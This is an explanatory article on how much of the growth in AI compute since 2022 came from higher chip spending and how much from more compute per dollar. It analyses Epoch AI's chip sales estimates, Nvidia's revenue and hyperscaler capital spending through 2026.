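# How much of the growth in AI compute since 2022 came from spending and how much from cheaper compute

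## What does it mean to split compute growth into dollars and compute per dollar?

AI compute is the computing power that companies and researchers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, and the combined power of the world's AI chips has grown several-fold a year since 2022. It has grown because buyers have spent far more on chips and have gotten more computing power for each dollar. Splitting the growth means working out how much of it came from each of these two causes.

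The split matters mainly for predicting future growth, because budgets and hardware run into different limits at different times. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an exploratory survey of compute forecasting from a Stanford research programme, argues that if spending cannot pass some fixed share of a country's GDP, a compute trend that rests mostly on bigger budgets must eventually slow down. The survey adds that it was still unclear how much of the trend came from bigger budgets.

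### Chips and the units for counting them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training or running a model consists mostly of such calculations. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, calls its chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Google designs TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium.

A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOP it can do per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP without the "per second" measures an amount of work, such as the total computation in a training run.

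Counting chips would mislead, because their speeds differ so much. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as Nvidia's H100, and an older Google chip, the TPU v3, is about 6% as fast. Adding up FLOP/s is better, but a FLOP/s figure means little unless you know the number format behind it. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and it runs faster with fewer bits. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says that as a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed.

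There are two common ways round this. One is to count chips in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of how many AI chips the main designers have sold. Epoch takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The count includes the 8-bit operations that some chips do on whole numbers, though these are not strictly FLOP. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit formats because the major labs now use them widely.

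The other unit is total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones has the same score for both. US export controls use this unit. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

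For most chips the two units give the same ratios, because speed usually doubles when the bit width halves. The ratios differ for a chip that lacks a fast 8-bit mode. For example, a chip that does 500 trillion operations a second at either 16 or 8 bits has half the total processing performance of the chip in the previous paragraph, but only a quarter of its 8-bit speed. A change in the mix of chips can therefore make progress look faster or slower depending on the unit.

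Both units also rely on the peak speed in the manufacturer's specifications. Real workloads run slower than that, by an amount that depends on the software, how fast memory can supply data to the processor and how well the chips communicate with each other. This gap affects growth rates only if it changes over time. It probably does change, but peak speed is the only figure available for nearly every chip.

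### The identity

For any quarter or year,

compute added = dollars spent × compute per dollar

A buyer who spends $10 billion at a rate of 100 units of compute per million dollars gets a million units. The equation can't turn out false, since compute per dollar is nothing more than the compute sold divided by the dollars spent. Epoch AI calculates it in just that way for every quarter since the start of 2023:

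compute per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

where both sums run over all the types of chip on sale that quarter. The result is an average in which each chip counts according to how much money went into it, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take two imaginary chips. The old one costs $10,000 and supplies 1 unit of compute, and the new one costs $20,000 and supplies 4. If buyers put a million dollars into each, they get 100 units from the old chips and 200 from the new, or 150 per million dollars. If they then move all their money to the new chip, they get 200 per million. Compute per dollar has gone up by a third, and yet neither chip has changed in price or speed.

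The price of a single chip, however, is a poor guide to the cost of compute. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost about six times as much as its 2016 P100, but Epoch AI estimates that it provides seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s.

The equation is exact, but its inputs are estimates, and they are not independent of each other. Chip companies don't consistently publish how many units they sell. For Nvidia, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the number of chips by allocating the company's reported revenue among chip types and dividing by an estimated price. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and the closely related H200, which makes 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Spending is the same in both cases, so the lower price raises estimated compute per dollar, and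 therefore total compute, by about a fifth. For Amazon, the paper infers the number of chips largely from the size of the company's data centers and takes the price from an analyst firm. An error in that price doesn't change total compute, but it shifts spending and compute per dollar in opposite directions.

### Why the shares use logarithms

Suppose spending on chips doubles in a year while compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5. Buyers then add three times as much compute as the year before, because 2 × 1.5 = 3. Splitting this growth means working out how much of it came from higher spending and how much from more compute per dollar.

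Percentage growth in compute can't be divided cleanly between spending and compute per dollar, because the two multiply. If spending rises 100% and compute per dollar rises 50%, compute rises 200%, which is 50 points more than their sum. Those 50 points are the extra computation that the added dollars bought because chips were better, so they belong to both causes. Crediting the causes one after the other gives a split that depends on the order. If spending doubles first, compute goes from 1 to 2, and better chips then take it from 2 to 3, so each cause gets half the credit. If chips improve first, compute goes from 1 to 1.5, and the doubling of spending then takes it from 1.5 to 3, so spending gets three quarters.

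Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

log(growth in compute) = log(growth in spending) + log(growth in compute per dollar)

"Growth" here means the growth factor, which is 2 for a doubling and 3 for a tripling. If spending doubles and compute per dollar rises by a factor of 1.5, total compute triples. The logarithms of the two factors add up to the logarithm of the total, so dividing each by the total gives its share of the growth. Spending's share is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, and compute per dollar's share is log 1.5 ÷ log 3, or 37%, whatever the base of the logarithm. Measured in doublings, a tripling is about 1.58, of which higher spending accounts for 1 and higher compute per dollar for 0.58.

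Spending's log share stays the same when identical years of growth are combined, but a share based on percentage increases changes. In a single year when spending rises 100% and compute per dollar rises 50%, the percentage method attributes 100/150, or 67%, of the growth to spending, close to the log share of 63%. If that growth repeats for five years, spending grows 32-fold, a rise of 3,100%, and compute per dollar grows about 7.6-fold, a rise of 659%. The percentage method then attributes 82% of the growth to spending, while the log share is still 63%.

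When one factor shrinks while total compute grows, its log share is negative and the other factor's is above 100%. For example, if spending triples while compute per dollar falls by a tenth, the shares are about 111% and −11%, because spending alone would have raised compute by more than it actually rose. When compute has barely grown, the shares mean very little, because calculating them involves dividing by a number close to zero.

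The split also doesn't show what caused the growth. Cheaper computation may be part of the reason companies buy so much of it, in which case some of the growth attributed to spending would not have happened without better chips. Price changes can distort the split too. If a chip designer raises its prices by 20% and customers buy the same chips, measured spending rises by 20%, compute per dollar falls by a sixth, and the amount of compute bought stays the same.

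### New compute and installed compute

So far "compute" has meant the compute that buyers add in a given period, which is a flow. Installed compute, the combined power of all AI chips in existence at a given date, is a stock. The two can grow at very different rates. The table below shows an imaginary world that starts with 5 units of installed compute, all added the year before, and in which chips never wear out.

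| Year | Compute added | Growth in compute added | Installed at year's end | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2× | 15 | 3× |
| 2 | 40 | 4× | 55 | 3.7× |
| 3 | 60 | 1.5× | 115 | 2.1× |

In year 3 the growth of new compute drops from fourfold to 1.5-fold, but the installed total still more than doubles, because the 60 new units exceed the 55 already installed. If sales then stayed at 60, the stock would grow another 1.5-fold in year 4. The stock can therefore keep growing quickly for some time after sales growth slows. This matters here because Epoch AI estimates that growth in the compute sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

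The identity suits the flow best, since this year's dollars buy this year's chips at this year's prices. It also holds for the stock, which equals all the dollars ever spent times the average compute per dollar of those purchases. That average includes every old chip at its old price, so it lags behind improvements in hardware.

Epoch AI counts the chips that designers have delivered, which is not the same as growth in working machines and doesn't match it closely from quarter to quarter. Delivered chips can wait for a data center to be ready, and the count doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Ignoring retirements probably matters little while sales grow this fast. In the toy table, scrapping everything from before year 2 would cut the final stock only from 115 to 100.

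### Which dollars, and which price

Nominal dollars are the sums people paid. Constant dollars adjust those sums for inflation, so a dollar has the same general buying power in every year. Epoch AI uses the US consumer price index to convert each quarter's chip spending into late-2025 dollars.

The choice between nominal and constant dollars shifts the split a little. If spending doubled in nominal dollars in the earlier example and inflation was 3%, then in constant dollars spending grew 1.94 times and compute per dollar grew 1.545 times. The product is still 3, because inflation doesn't change the number of chips, but spending's share falls from 63% to 60%. Either kind of dollar works as long as both factors use it. Multiplying growth in nominal spending by growth in compute per constant dollar would give 3.09 instead of 3. This mistake is easy to make because the sales database lists chip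 costs in nominal dollars, while Epoch's main series for compute per dollar uses constant ones.

Compute per dollar also depends on what the dollar pays for. A purchase price covers only the chip, while a rental price, the hourly rate that a cloud company charges, also covers electricity, the building, staff and the company's profit. Purchase prices give FLOP/s per dollar, a rate of work that lasts as long as the chip does, while rental prices give FLOP per dollar, a total amount of work. Comparing the two requires assuming a lifetime for the chip. A hypothetical chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, costs $25,000 and runs at full speed for four years delivers about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar of its purchase price. Rented at $2 an hour, the same chip delivers 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar. Most of that gap comes from the other expenses and profit that the rental price includes.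 Rental rates can also fall in a glut or rise in a shortage without any change in the hardware.

Even purchase prices are not quite comparable. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit margin, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers and pay roughly what their manufacturing partners charge. Their chips therefore appear to provide more compute per dollar than they would at the price an outside buyer would pay. When Google buys more of its own chips and fewer of Nvidia's, average compute per dollar rises partly because it pays Nvidia's margin on fewer chips. None of these prices includes servers or buildings, so spending on chips and spending on data centers are different series.

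### The two forecasting frameworks

Two forecasts of AI progress make explicit assumptions about both spending and compute per dollar. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson (2023) extends that work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and asks how quickly AI would go from automating some mental work to automating all of it. Both multiply projected spending by the compute a dollar is projected to buy, and then by a factor for better algorithms. Davidson writes the growth rate of the product as the sum of the three growth rates, which is the same step that produces log shares. Both forecasts are for the largest single training run, not the world's whole supply of chips.

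## How much AI compute has been added since 2022?

In the last quarter of 2022, buyers added about 90,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute. In the third quarter of 2025 they added about 3.9 million, or 43 times as much. Both totals are sums of the chip-by-chip estimates in Epoch AI's sales database as of January 2026.

Growth was much faster early in that period. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the sixfold growth of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was led by Nvidia's new H100. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further during this time, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the cause could be temporary. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

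### Why the older figure is higher

An earlier estimate, that AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, is still widely cited. Epoch AI produced it in January 2026 by fitting a single exponential trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onward, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This method averages the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply compute by 37.5, about the same as three years of 3.3-fold growth. The January estimate is therefore a fair average for the past few years, but it overstates the current pace. Three more years of 3.3-fold growth would multiply quarterly sales by 36, compared with 16 at 2.5-fold a year.

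The January page also describes the older figure as the growth of "total available computing capacity", but the trend line shows growth in the compute sold each quarter, not in the total.

The January data already showed the slowdown. The table below gives the compute sold in selected quarters, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last row's growth rates are annualized from three quarters.

| Quarter | All designers covered | Growth per year | Nvidia and Google only | Growth per year |
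|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | | 0.09 | |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9× | 0.53 | 5.9× |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 3.6× | 1.52 | 2.9× |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 2.6× | 3.17 | 2.7× |

The columns differ in 2024 because the database covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the start of that year. Adding their chips all at once makes growth in 2024 look faster than it was. Epoch AI judged the effect on the trend to be minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. But in Epoch's own January table, they account for a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. More than half of that was Amazon's, and Epoch has since cut its Amazon estimate sharply, so the distortion is probably smaller than that share would imply. For Nvidia and Google alone, growth had already dropped below threefold in 2024.

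### The installed stock

When Epoch released the database in January 2026, the chips in it totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. They would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

A later version of Epoch AI's documentation puts the total at about 20 million through the end of 2025, with more than 10 million of that sold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock roughly tripled that year, and buyers added 2.7 times as much compute as they had in 2024.

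Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that total compute capacity, measured by the chips' rated speed, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The sales data, with the Amazon numbers corrected, imply a stock of about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so the stock in mid-2026 was probably a little over 30 million. The 4.6 in Li's title refers to growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

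Growth in the stock slowed later than growth in sales, as expected. In the January data, the stock grew more than fourfold during 2024, when sales growth was already well below its 2023 peak. It then tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will settle at 2.5-fold too.

In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that the installed compute of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That average includes part of the H100 surge, so growth before the surge must have been slower.

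### From Nvidia's revenue to a count of chips

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, so the accuracy of the totals depends mostly on how well Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales. Epoch converts Nvidia's reported revenue into an estimate of compute in four steps.

Epoch starts with what Nvidia calls compute revenue, which is its data center revenue minus networking equipment. This came to $111 billion from February to October 2025. A little of it comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch counts 95–99% as hardware.

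Epoch then divides the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present quarterly results. For instance, they said Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100, made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. Two quarters later, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, accounted for two thirds of Blackwell revenue.

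The third step is to divide the revenue from each chip model by its estimated selling price, which gives the number of chips. Prices come from press reports and analysts and vary a lot. For the H100 and the similar H200, Epoch assumes $27,000–35,000 in 2023, a year of reported shortages, and $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia's customers mostly buy these chips in racks of 72. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of B200s costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip. But part of that pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and part can go to other companies that supply components or assemble the servers. Epoch therefore assumes a price of $33,000–42,000 for a B200 and 10–20% more for a B300.

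Finally, Epoch multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's rated speed relative to the H100. The table shows the calculation for July to September 2025, using Epoch's central estimates.

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents per chip | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1.37 million |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 0.88 million |
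| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 0.13 million |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | under 0.01 million |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1.03 million | | 2.37 million |

The H20 is a slower version that Nvidia made to sell in China under US export rules. The B300 costs more than the B200 but has the same 8-bit rating. Much of the extra money probably pays for more memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

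The result is quite sensitive to price. If B300s sold for $38,000, the low end of Epoch's range, the same revenue would pay for 1.55 million H100-equivalents. At $49,000, the high end, it would pay for 1.2 million.

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. To convert between them, Epoch AI assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter, which smooths out sudden changes in sales, such as those caused by the launch of a new chip.

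The database's revenue column understates spending for 2023. It is calculated by multiplying the number of chips by a fixed price for each type of chip, which for the H100 is $25,000 in every year. But the model that estimates the number of chips uses an average H100 price of about $30,700 for 2023. Using the revenue column directly would therefore distort a split between spending and compute per dollar.

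### The check against Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, for $100 billion through October 2025. It had also shipped 3 million Blackwell chips. Neither total includes China. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately.

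Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, close to Huang's count, but it attributes $126 billion of revenue to them, a quarter more than Huang's figure. The chip counts are close only because the model's average price is also higher, at roughly $29,000 instead of $25,000. Epoch had raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement, so the agreement on Hopper chips is weaker evidence than it seems.

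Epoch lists several possible reasons for the extra $26 billion. Huang may have rounded. Some of the money may have paid for server parts, software or the L40, a cheaper data center chip that Epoch leaves out. However, one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. Epoch may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to other generations.

The Blackwell count is a better test. The model's estimate of 2.54 million chips is about 15% below Huang's 3 million. Assigning too much revenue to Hopper would help explain both errors. Moving the roughly $8 billion attributed to the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips to Blackwell would add about 210,000 Blackwell chips, a little under half of the shortfall. Blackwell prices below Epoch's estimates could account for the rest. If the true number is 3 million and the missing chips are B200s and B300s, the database lacks about 1.2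 million H100-equivalents, or 6–7% of the installed stock at that time.

These errors are small for an estimate based on revenue and press reports. But Huang gave cumulative totals, which can't show whether Epoch placed the sales in the right quarters, and the growth rates depend on that timing.

### Google, Amazon and the other designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that does the physical design and orders them from a manufacturer. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Broadcom's executives have said custom processors make up 65–70% of this revenue and networking chips the rest. Subtracting about $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

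Epoch estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. It assumes a gross margin of around 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to produce costs Google $2,500. By this method, the TPU v7 costs about $12,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same price, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At that price, Google would have got 50% more v7s for the same money. Epoch also has to estimate how production divides among TPU models, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so.

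TPUs matter more to the total now than they did in January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the previous quarter's compute from 65% more chips, because newer TPUs are faster. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).

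The largest known error was in the estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first inferred the total from two large data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the two sites held about 1.3 million of the chips. Epoch AI guessed that this was around half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI now uses that number and describes its first estimate as about 1.8 times too high.

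The correction removes around 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of the total that Epoch announced in January. The share is small, but the true number was well outside the stated range, and Epoch had noted in the January database that it was relatively confident shipments had passed 2 million. The stated ranges for other chips with little direct evidence may also be too narrow.

Epoch relies on outside analysts for its estimate of Huawei's chips, and they disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 650,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, while Bernstein projected 350,000 and Bloomberg around 300,000. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 for all Ascend models. Epoch follows SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000,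 which is below that interval.

AMD has disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch has to guess what fraction of AMD's data center revenue came from AI chips, and its range for a single quarter can be as wide as 25–40%. The database now also covers Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that reports the number of chips it sold in its annual report. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, but each has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so they add less than 0.3% to that year's total.

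None of these smaller designers can change the total much. Nvidia and Google accounted for about 81% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025, even before Epoch cut its Amazon numbers.

### What the count leaves out

The data for 2022 cover Nvidia from the end of January and Google only from November, and they leave out every chip sold before 2022. Because the count starts near zero, the installed total appears to grow more than fivefold in 2023, which overstates the real growth. Sales growth is less distorted because it compares one quarter's chips with another's, but even the sales trend is reliable only from about the end of 2022.

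The total leaves out several chip designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel aimed to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100, but Epoch AI doubts that it came close. Chips from Microsoft, Cerebras and Groq are also missing. Epoch thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it says this estimate rests partly on a general sense of the industry. Leaving them out lowers the total but affects growth rates only if their share changes.

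Owners rarely reveal when they switch chips on, so it is hard to say how many delivered chips are not yet running. If installation took three months, the working stock at the end of September 2025 would have been what designers had delivered by the end of June, or about 12.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter less than the 16.5 million in the January data. A constant delay would shift the growth curve later without changing the growth rate for sales, but if the delay were lengthening, perhaps from a shortage of power or buildings, working compute would be growing more slowly than deliveries.

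The count also includes retired chips, but they matter less. Epoch estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so some of the chips sold in 2022 are probably out of service. But all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the stock would have been about 8% smaller than the count.

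## How fast has spending grown?

The growth rate of spending on AI compute depends heavily on what counts as spending. Hyperscaler capex is everything that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spend on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets. Nvidia's compute revenue covers only one chip designer and excludes networking. Tracked chip spending is Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers paid for the chips in its sales database, whoever designed them.

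Tracked chip spending is the right measure for separating the effects of spending and cheaper compute, because it covers the same chips as the compute totals. However, it is available only for 2023 to 2025. Capex and Nvidia's revenue come from company accounts and are available from 2022 into the autumn of 2026. The table shows all three measures in billions of dollars.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Nvidia compute revenue | Tracked chip spending |
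|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | 11 | |
| 2023 | 154 | 39 | 39 |
| 2024 | 241 | 102 | 120 |
| 2025 | 416 | about 155 | 196 |
| 2026 | 777 (forecast) | | |

The capex column comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. It appears to count cash spending by the same five companies, since its $97 billion for 2020 is close to the $95 billion that FactSet (2026), a financial data company, gives for them. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so the table lists each one under the previous calendar year (fiscal 2023 is listed as 2022). Nvidia's 2025 entry is an estimate for the calendar year. The last column adds up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which are in late-2025 dollars. In nominal dollars, the 2023 total would be about $36.5 billion.

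From 2022 to 2025, capex grew 2.6-fold while Nvidia's compute revenue grew about 14-fold. Using capex as a proxy for spending on AI chips would therefore miss most of the growth.

### Hyperscaler capex

Epoch AI finds that hyperscaler capex grew 72% a year (90% confidence interval: 66–78%) from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Capex totaled nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

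That growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch starts its trend just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which makes sense for measuring the AI boom, but capex was at a low point then. In Vanguard's series, capex fell 3% in 2023, then grew 64% a year from 2023 to 2025. From 2022 to 2025, it grew only 38% a year.

Epoch's total for 2025 is higher than Vanguard's $416 billion, probably because Epoch includes new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Companies treat these leases differently in the capex they announce. Microsoft counts the full value of new finance leases, along with equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta counts only the principal it repays on its leases, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. To treat companies consistently, Epoch collects separate figures for cash purchases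 and new finance leases from each company's financial filings, but it has to approximate the leases for Meta and Oracle. It leaves out operating leases, which are more like ordinary rentals.

How capex is defined can change its growth rate a lot. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion by its own definition but $39.4 billion in cash. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 84% from a year earlier, using figures that include finance leases for Amazon and Microsoft. *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, counts only cash spending and reports a 108% rise for what appear to be the same four companies. Cash purchases must have grown faster than leases over that year.

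Capex growth in 2026 has been at least as fast as the earlier trend. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the four companies spent more than $130 billion on capex in the first quarter. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, which brought the total for the first nine months to over $515 billion. The table shows third-quarter figures for each company, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capex.

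| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Capex guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 | −26.1 |

The cash flow figures are from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese business report on the same earnings season. The capex figures and guidance are from Fitzgerald.

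The four companies' combined spending guidance started the year at a little over $640 billion. Microsoft recently cut its own by $5 billion because some computing capacity it expected from other companies arrived late, and its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Epoch AI extended its trend to 2026 and got $770 billion for all five hyperscalers, more than companies and analysts were predicting at the time. By July, FactSet put the companies' guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. FactSet attributes part of this to higher prices for components, especially memory chips. Higher memory prices increase capex without adding compute, so some of the growth in 2026 comes from servers getting more expensive.

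### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and about $102 billion in fiscal 2025. It grew 3.4-fold in fiscal 2024 and 2.6-fold in fiscal 2025.

Epoch AI's table lists about $155 billion of spending on Nvidia's H100, H200, H20 and Blackwell chips in calendar 2025, which suggests that growth slowed to around 50%. This growth rate is rough because it compares an estimate in constant dollars with reported revenue for a slightly different 12 months.

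Growth has since picked up again. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for August to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. That figure includes networking, so it isn't directly comparable to the compute revenue above. But compute made up most of data center revenue in earlier years, so the total probably couldn't have doubled unless compute revenue also grew very fast.

Nvidia expects growth to continue. Its total revenue was $115.8 billion in that quarter, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next one, which has an extra week. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

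### Spending on all tracked chips

Tracked chip spending grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year over the two years. Fourth-quarter spending shows a similar slowdown. It grew 2.5-fold, from $15.5 billion in 2023 to $38.5 billion in 2024, and then 1.6-fold, to $60.1 billion in 2025.

Adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei to the database slightly exaggerates the 2024 jump in spending, as it does with the compute totals. Without the roughly $5 billion for AMD's chips and the $1.3 billion for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, spending would have risen 2.9-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Excluding Huawei as well would lower the increase a bit more.

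The slowdown in 2025 happened mostly in the first half of the year. Quarterly spending rose only from $38.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $42.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025. One reason was that purchases of the H20 fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.2 billion in the third, as the US tightened its rules on exports to China. But spending on everything else rose quickly, and total quarterly spending grew 40% between the second and fourth quarters, a pace that would nearly double it in a year. Nvidia's 2026 results suggest that spending has kept growing at about that pace, though Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 were too incomplete to include.

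In the table of yearly spending, chip spending in 2023 equals Nvidia's compute revenue, even though the spending figure also includes Google's chips. The main reason is probably that Nvidia's fiscal 2024 leaves out January 2023 and includes January 2024, when buyers were spending roughly $5 billion more a month. Another reason is that Nvidia's revenue includes software and cheaper chips that Epoch doesn't count.

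Google's and Amazon's own chips have little effect on these totals. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together account for about $13.5 billion, or 7%, of spending in 2025. Their share of the compute is larger because they cost much less per unit of compute. You et al. use an analyst's estimate of about $4,000 for a Trainium2, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100.

### How much of capex goes to AI chips?

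Capex grew more slowly than chip spending, largely because AI chips were a small part of capex when the boom began. Hyperscalers don't disclose how much they spend on AI chips, but a rough estimate is possible.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Suppose they accounted for 60% of chip spending in 2023, 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The table shows their resulting chip spending, in billions of dollars, divided by Vanguard's capex figures.

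| Year | Tracked chip spending | Assumed hyperscaler share | Hyperscalers' chip spending | As a share of their capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 60% | 23 | 15% |
| 2024 | 120 | 65% | 78 | 32% |
| 2025 | 196 | 70% | 137 | 33% |

By this estimate, the share of capex going to AI chips doubled in 2024 and then barely changed. The doubling doesn't depend much on the assumptions, because the 2023 share would be only 13–18% if hyperscalers bought anywhere from 50% to 70% of the chips that year. With Epoch's broader definition of capex, which includes leases, the 2025 share would be a little under 30%.

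The weakest step is using the hyperscalers' share of compute as their share of spending. Google and Amazon pay less for compute from their own chips, so the hyperscalers' share of spending is probably lower than their share of compute. But 71% is their share of all the compute installed so far, and since that share was rising, they must have bought more than 71% of the newest compute. These errors work in opposite directions, but there's no reason to think they cancel exactly.

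Broader categories of equipment show a smaller shift in spending. FactSet finds that processors and servers made up about 43% of the five companies' data center capex in 2022, and expects about 60% in 2026. This category includes ordinary processors, memory and servers, so hyperscalers were already spending a lot on it before the boom. AI hardware then displaced some of the ordinary servers, which is why the share for AI chips doubled while the broader share rose by less than half. FactSet expects spending on processors and servers to reach $380 billion in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 figure, and again attributes part of the increase to memory prices.

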